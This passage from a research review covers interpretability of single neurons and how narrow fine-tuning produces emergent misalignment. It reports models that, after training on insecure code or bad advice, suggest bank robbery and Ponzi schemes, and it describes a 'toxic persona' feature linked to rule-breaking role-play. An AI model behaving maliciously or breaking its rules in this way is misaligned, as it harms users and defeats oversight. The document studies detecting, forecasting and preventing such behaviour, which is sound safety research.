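The held-out sentences follow the same templates as the training sentences and have the same kinds of subject, so success on them shows that the circuit works for new words in a familiar construction. The team found and tested a circuit for each construction separately, so the results don't show whether the neurons found with "The secretaries near the cars" also handle "The athlete that the managers like". A simple next step would be to test each circuit on the other three constructions. Sentences in which the verb comes before its subject would be a harder test.

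### What the agreement neurons respond to

Arora and colleagues looked at individual units in a larger circuit of 500 neurons for sentences like the one about the secretaries. One responds to plural nouns in several languages, as one would hope. Others are odder, partly because activations in these MLPs can be positive or negative, and the two signs can have different meanings. For example, one of the most important neurons is positive for the English word "it" and negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another is positive at the end of phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative for plural forms in languages other than English.

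A small group of neurons can therefore carry a behaviour without each neuron having one meaning. If a neuron responds to both Russian text and grammatical number, its response to Russian is irrelevant in an English sentence about secretaries, and within that narrow set of inputs it may act as a clean signal for number. Describing it only as a signal for number could fail on text that mixes the two languages. Faithfulness and completeness cannot reveal this problem, because they measure how well a circuit does its job, not whether people can describe what its parts respond to. Finding neuron circuits as small as those made of autoencoder features doesn't show that neurons are as easy to understand as those features.

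### From Dallas to Austin

The second case study by Arora and colleagues uses questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which the model has to answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had studied this task in 2025 with cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders and are trained to reproduce what the MLPs compute. Arora and colleagues traced the neurons behind the answer in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions.

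For the Dallas question, their method found 257 neurons. They selected 23 with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's answer in a way that fitted their labels, but scaling the "state" group did not change it.

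The six groups match the ones Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model, but the match is not fully independent because the team chose the neurons by hand and already knew which groups to expect. Some labels also fit loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and a "say Austin" neuron has a description about words ending in "un". The six groups leave out the other 234 neurons, which make up over 90 per cent of the circuit.

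The best evidence for a single neuron comes from the "say a capital" group. The description of its most important neuron concerns the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The team varied this neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value across 50 questions about different cities. In most cases, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron therefore has a consistent role beyond the Dallas question, though only within one form of question.

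This is compatible with the finding by Huang and colleagues of no causal role for neurons with high-scoring descriptions. They chose neurons by their descriptions and then looked for effects, whereas Arora and colleagues read the descriptions only after choosing neurons by their effects. Some neurons can strongly affect a model's answer even if a good description is a poor guide to which ones they are.

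A neuron can also help with a task that its description doesn't suggest. Arora and colleagues gave the model 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit of the sum, they found a neuron whose contribution to the output separated sums with that digit from the rest. When they compared sums ending in 1 with other sums, the neuron for the digit 1 contributed more to the sum ending in 1 in 99.9 per cent of comparisons. According to its automatic description, this neuron responds to the word "and" before a list, which gives no reason to expect it to help the model add 36 and 25.

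## Language models fine-tuned on narrow data

Arora and colleagues started with a model's answers and worked back to the neurons behind them. Researchers can also start with a known change to the training data, find what it alters inside the model, and check whether this explains the model's answers to unrelated questions. If every step worked, they could tell from a model's internals how a new data set will change its generalisation. Some have tried this with single neurons, but most of the progress since 2025 has come from studying directions in a model's activations, and much of it began with a change in behaviour that had already been noticed.

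### Matching training text to neurons

The most direct attempt is in *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*. The researchers trained three-layer language models with 12.2 million weights on Wikipedia articles and recorded every change to the weights. Each training step uses a batch of 20 short passages, and the change in a weight $w$ is a sum with one term per passage:

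$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial w}$$

Here $L_i$ is the model's error on passage $i$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The researchers first compared each whole batch with the changes it caused and found no relationship, so they stored each passage's term separately. This took 882 gigabytes, even for a model this small.

The researchers kept only the largest weight changes at each training step. For each weight, they collected the passages that had caused its large changes and looked for words that were unusually common in them. For one weight, these words were "slam", "finals", "scoring" and "federer", and "federer" was about six times as frequent in those passages as in the training text overall. Weights that changed together often belonged to the same neuron, so the researchers pooled the passages for each neuron. They then fixed the neuron at zero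 and checked whether the model's next-word predictions changed.

One neuron in the last layer changed sharply when the model trained on passages containing "war". The model predicted "war" in 232 places with the neuron present, removed, or in both cases. Removing the neuron changed the prediction in 130 of them. In the examples given, the model predicts "war" only after the removal, so the neuron had been suppressing the word. Its average activation on "war" was not among the ten highest or the ten lowest in the layer, so a search for the most active neurons would have missed it.

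"War" only partly describes this neuron. Removing the neuron also changed all seven predictions of "kakapo", a word the method had not linked to it. The method picked out 46 of the 1,200 neurons in the whole model. For 23 of these, all in the last layer, at least some of the linked words matched predictions that changed when the neuron was removed. The researchers tested the neurons on the same text that had changed them, so the experiment links training data to neurons but not to behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

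The researchers also warn that the method could miss features that don't line up with neurons. If a feature lies along a direction spread evenly over 200 neurons, a change of size 1 along that direction changes each neuron by only $1/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.07. Training could build such a feature entirely through changes below the cut-off, which the researchers could not distinguish from noise.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

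In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and found the same effect when they trained models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

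The effect is less general than the early reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the best-known results came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for their interesting answers. The misalignment rate was 20 per cent on those and 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 openly available models on insecure code, and only two, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of their training runs.

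They also found that misalignment appears late in training. In one run, a model had learned 93 per cent of the skill of writing insecure code by step 8 of 40 but showed no detectable misalignment until later. The same data can therefore lead to different generalisation depending on when training stops. Early stopping prevented misalignment in all seven affected runs, and in five of them the model kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. But the researchers found the safe stopping points by testing for misalignment, so they had to know what to look for.

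### Turning features up and down

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and ranked the features by how much more active they were in the fine-tuned model. They then tested the top 1,000 by steering, or adding a multiple of each feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes.

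This left ten features with strong effects. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, and also on prompts that ask a model to play a character who ignores the model's rules. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm.

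One proposed explanation is that the model learned many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. A malicious character is more likely to write insecure code, so strengthening that character reduces the error on the fine-tuning data. The same character also answers questions about money or politics maliciously, which would explain why fine-tuning on insecure code changes the model's answers on those subjects too.

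The results of retraining fit this account. Fine-tuning the misaligned coding model on correct health advice reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.5 per cent in 35 steps, although the advice contained no code. The resulting model was still more likely to write insecure code than one retrained on secure code, so the health advice had reversed the broad change in character more completely than it had removed the narrow skill.

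No single feature accounts for everything the models did. Turning up the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. Models trained on different subjects also misbehaved in different ways, and none of these patterns matched the effect of any one feature.

The most promising result for prediction comes from mixing good and bad training data. Misalignment appeared when bad examples made up 75 per cent of the code data or 25 per cent of the health advice data. But the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5 per cent, when tests still found no misalignment, so monitoring it would have given an earlier warning than the tests did.

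However, they had chosen this feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned. They acknowledge that this was an easy case, because they knew the behaviour, had prompts that produced it and could detect it automatically. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A researcher who did not know about the misalignment would have had to guess which of the 100 mattered, without knowing which behaviour to test for when steering with each feature.

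### When the feature rises but the behaviour does not

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in four openly available models with 7 to 27 billion weights (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful advice and compared it with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, to cancel out changes caused by the subject alone. The models fine-tuned on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time, even though they are much smaller than the two models that insecure code consistently affected.

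They selected 126 features that had changed a lot and had suggestive descriptions, such as manipulation or sarcasm. Turning up 25 of these caused misalignment. They also steered random features from the same lists of large changes. In the three models where they report this comparison, steering the selected features produced misaligned answers 2 to 5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 0.2 per cent or less for the random ones. The descriptions therefore helped to find features that affect behaviour, whereas the size of a feature's change did not correlate with the effect of steering.

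Steering also cannot show how much a feature contributed to the original effect. In one model, turning up a single feature produced 62 per cent misaligned answers, while fine-tuning had produced at most 35 per cent. Steering can push a feature much further than training did, so the result shows the feature's effect at that strength.

Vetter and colleagues then tried to go from features back to data. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated each of 23 features, and fine-tuned the model on the top 1,000. In 21 cases the feature became more active, as they had expected. Yet training on such documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, even after they had cleaned up the text and given each document a matching question. These are the results for the largest model:

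| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers (%) | Incoherent answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice written by a language model | 35.0 | 5.4 |
| Web documents that activate the feature, cleaned up | 4.6 | 32.1 |
| Questions and answers that a language model based on those documents | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Questions and answers that a language model based on random documents | 4.0 | similar |

The subject of the documents matters, since the third row is well above the fourth. Their form matters too. A feature can also become more active without the model showing the behaviour that steering the feature produces. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning connects a character the model already has to its role as an assistant, rather than teaching it a new one, and that documents by human authors do not make this connection. They could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or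 the machine-written style was responsible.

*Patterning* (2026) reports more success in choosing data to produce a change inside a network. The researcher chooses the structure they want, then calculates how much weight to give each part of the training data. In several settings, this changed the structures that formed during training as predicted.

### Traces of the training subject

Fine-tuning can leave traces even when the input has nothing to do with the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned to have some known peculiarity, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and calculated the average difference in activations at each of the first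 five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\big(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x)\big)$$

The researchers then used the model itself to put this difference into words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When they added a larger multiple of the difference while the model was writing, it produced text like its fine-tuning data, whatever the prompt.

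To check that they were not reading too much into the words, the researchers gave the results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. GPT-5 identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of cases when it had these results and could ask the models five questions. Without the results, it did so in 39 per cent of cases, even with 50 questions.

This result shows that a model's internals can reveal what it was trained on, but they reveal less about how it will behave. Someone who knows that a model was trained on data about investments still can't tell whether it will recommend crime. Six of the 33 models had emergent misalignment, and GPT-5 reliably detected harmful training data or unusual behaviour in three of them without asking any questions.

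Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning example is about baking, a model can reduce its error by keeping the concept of baking slightly active at all times. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the trace with the original model's. This increased errors on the fine-tuning data but reduced errors on ordinary text in two of three models, so the trace had been making those two models worse on ordinary text.

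Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces. One unrelated example for every ten fine-tuning examples greatly reduced them, and with equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. In some models, the added text also weakened the false beliefs the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Broad training to turn a model into a chat assistant left few or no traces.

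They therefore warn against using narrowly fine-tuned models as stand-ins for ordinary ones when testing interpretability methods, because a method that finds the change in such a model may only be detecting an artificially strong trace. The warning also applies to the persona features, and Wang and colleagues themselves expected such narrow data to make misalignment one of the most prominent changes in their models.

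*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested how the procedure for generating training data affects a fine-tuned peculiarity, in this case one about military submarines. Using a different procedure made the change consistently harder to read and altered which training methods produced the most readable models. Two models with the same intended peculiarity can therefore differ greatly in how readable it is.

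### Persona vectors

The methods so far compare a model before and after fine-tuning, so they cannot give a warning until training is over. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, can be calculated from the original model alone. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the researcher begins with a description of a trait, such as flattering the user. An automatic procedure collects the model's activations with and without the trait, and the vector is the difference between the two averages:

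$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{no trait}}$$

To screen a training example, one compares the activations for the answer in the data with those of the original model and measures the difference along $v$:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{(h_{\text{data}} - h_{\text{model}})\cdot v}{|v|}$$

Suppose a layer has two units, whose average activations are (3, 3) with the trait and (1, 1) without it, so $v$ is (2, 2). If the answer in the data raises the activations by (1, 3), the shift is 8/2.83, or about 2.8. If it changes them by (2, −2), the shift is 0, even though each unit's activation changes by 2. Someone who watched only unit 1 might think the second answer affects the trait more than the first, and someone who watched only unit 2 might think it affects the trait less.

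According to the textbook, a large shift is a sign that an example is likely to change the model's character, and this can catch examples that language-model content filters miss. Researchers can make the prediction without fine-tuning the model, but they have to name the trait they are looking for. To predict the effect of fine-tuning on insecure code, they would have had to think of testing programming data for malice.

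Persona vectors also have limits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found traits for which the standard procedure could not produce a vector, and argues that the vectors are better for describing a model's tendencies than for adjusting them. It leaves open whether the descriptions still hold after fine-tuning, which matters when using a vector calculated on the original model to predict the behaviour of the fine-tuned one. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed four such vectors through a model's original training, but left the question of which data produce them to later work.

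### Why these studies use directions

Persona vectors, the features that Vetter and colleagues steered, and the traces that Minder and colleagues found all lie in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. No function such as ReLU acts on each of these numbers separately, just as none does in the BERT outputs that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied, so there is little reason for a property to correspond to a single number. Failing to find a single number for malice in the residual stream would therefore be weak evidence about whether a single neuron represents it.

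A fairer test would look at the neurons inside the MLPs, where Arora and colleagues found small circuits for grammar. One could compare those neurons before and after fine-tuning on insecure code, remove the ones that changed most, and see whether the misaligned answers disappeared. If they did, that would show that the change can be found in single neurons, though not that each neuron has a simple description.

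*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked for specific components among attention heads rather than neurons. It ranked heads in models fine-tuned on different data, and three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every model. Activations at these locations in one model could partly replace those in another. Different harmful data sets may therefore act through some of the same components, which would help researchers monitor new models.

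### Changing generalisation without changing the data

If a direction explains how a model generalises, interfering with it during training should change what the model learns from the same data. Casademunt and colleagues used this idea in concept ablation fine-tuning. They identify directions for unwanted concepts and remove them from the activations while the model trains. For a direction $v$ of length 1, this replaces the activations $h$ with

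$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

Because the direction is removed during training, later layers receive the same input however active it was, so making it more active at that point does not reduce the training loss. The model has to fit the data in some other way. After training, the researchers stop removing the direction and test the model as usual.

Schreiber and Goldstein report that this reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models that Casademunt and colleagues tested. They rate the method's balance between safety and task performance above that of their own early stopping, but caution that such comparisons are limited because researchers have tested the other methods on at most two models. The tenfold reduction is stronger evidence than results from steering a finished model, because it shows that the direction affected what the model learned in training. It is also evidence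 that the data alone don't determine generalisation. But the method requires a sparse autoencoder for each model, and people who can interpret its features and know which concepts are unwanted.

Removing a direction also does not necessarily remove every effect of narrow training. When Minder and colleagues applied concept ablation to their own models, it barely reduced the traces of the training subject.

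Researchers can also use persona vectors in the opposite way, by adding the unwanted direction during training. Suppose that fitting the data requires a shift along the "flattery" vector. If the researcher adds that shift, training doesn't need to change the model's weights to produce it. When the researcher stops adding it, the model should be about as flattering as it was before training.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat this and concept ablation as versions of one idea, which is to account for an unwanted property by other means so that the model does not need to learn it. They tested several versions by rewriting 5 per cent of a model's training data to display traits such as cheerfulness or overconfidence. This was enough to teach the model the traits, and adding each trait's direction during training substantially reduced it. The researchers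 knew which directions to use because they had inserted the traits themselves.

### Forecasts made before training

Finding a relevant feature after a model behaves unexpectedly is easier than predicting the behaviour, because researchers can use what they saw to choose prompts, decide which features to keep and judge when to stop looking. They don't have that help when making a forecast, and in 2026 researchers began to test forecasts directly.

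Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, used a model's activations to make such forecasts. They averaged the activations that a data set produces in the original model, added a multiple of this average while the model answered test questions, and treated the answers as a forecast of what fine-tuning would do. Their data sets were meant to make a model favour an animal, place or politician without containing anything that readers could connect to it. The table shows how often one model named each favourite:

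| Favourite | Before fine-tuning (%) | Forecast (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are close. The Reagan forecast gets the direction of the change right but not its size, and the New York forecast gets both wrong. The reported results are also the best from a range of multiples, and the best multiple is hard to pick before the outcome is known.

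The method did not separate secure from insecure code either. It predicted unsafe answers in 45.1 per cent of cases after training on secure code and 44.9 per cent after training on insecure code. The actual figures were 47.9 and 45.4 per cent, up from 40.8. Secure code raised the rate slightly more than insecure code in this model, so the test included no clear case of emergent misalignment to predict.

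In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of forecasts made without looking inside the models. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 data sets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. A forecaster had to give the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given data set would make a given failure more common. The test cases used stronger models than those available for training the forecaster, and different data sets.

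The best forecaster had a language model read the data and rate how strongly and how broadly it encouraged bad behaviour. A simple statistical model then combined these ratings with how common the failure usually was and how the target model behaved before fine-tuning. Given one random case in which the failure became more common and one in which it did not, this forecaster gave the first a higher probability about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Leading language models asked only to state a probability scored between 48 and 65 per cent.

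These results are not directly comparable with those from activations, because the tasks differ. But they set a standard that internal evidence would have to beat, since reading a data set requires no access to the model's units. The forecaster also draws on the earlier work on features. It relies almost entirely on a rating of how broadly the data encourage bad behaviour, which Chen and colleagues included because Wang and colleagues had traced emergent misalignment to a general persona, so an explanation found after one surprising result can help to predict later cases of the same kind.

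Bhalla and colleagues use autoencoder features to inspect data before training. They compare preferred and rejected answers in a data set, look for features that differ between them, and treat each difference as a hypothesis about what the model will learn. When they applied this to Dolci, a widely used data set, they found that a model trained on it became easier to manipulate into breaking its rules. Features helped them choose what to test, but they still had to train the model to confirm the effect.

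All these forecasts cover failures that somebody has already listed. Chen and colleagues suggest leaving some kinds of failure out when building the forecaster, then checking whether it still flags the data that cause them. This test would be closer to the situation Betley and colleagues faced in 2025, when nobody had listed malicious answers to everyday questions as a possible effect of fine-tuning on insecure code.
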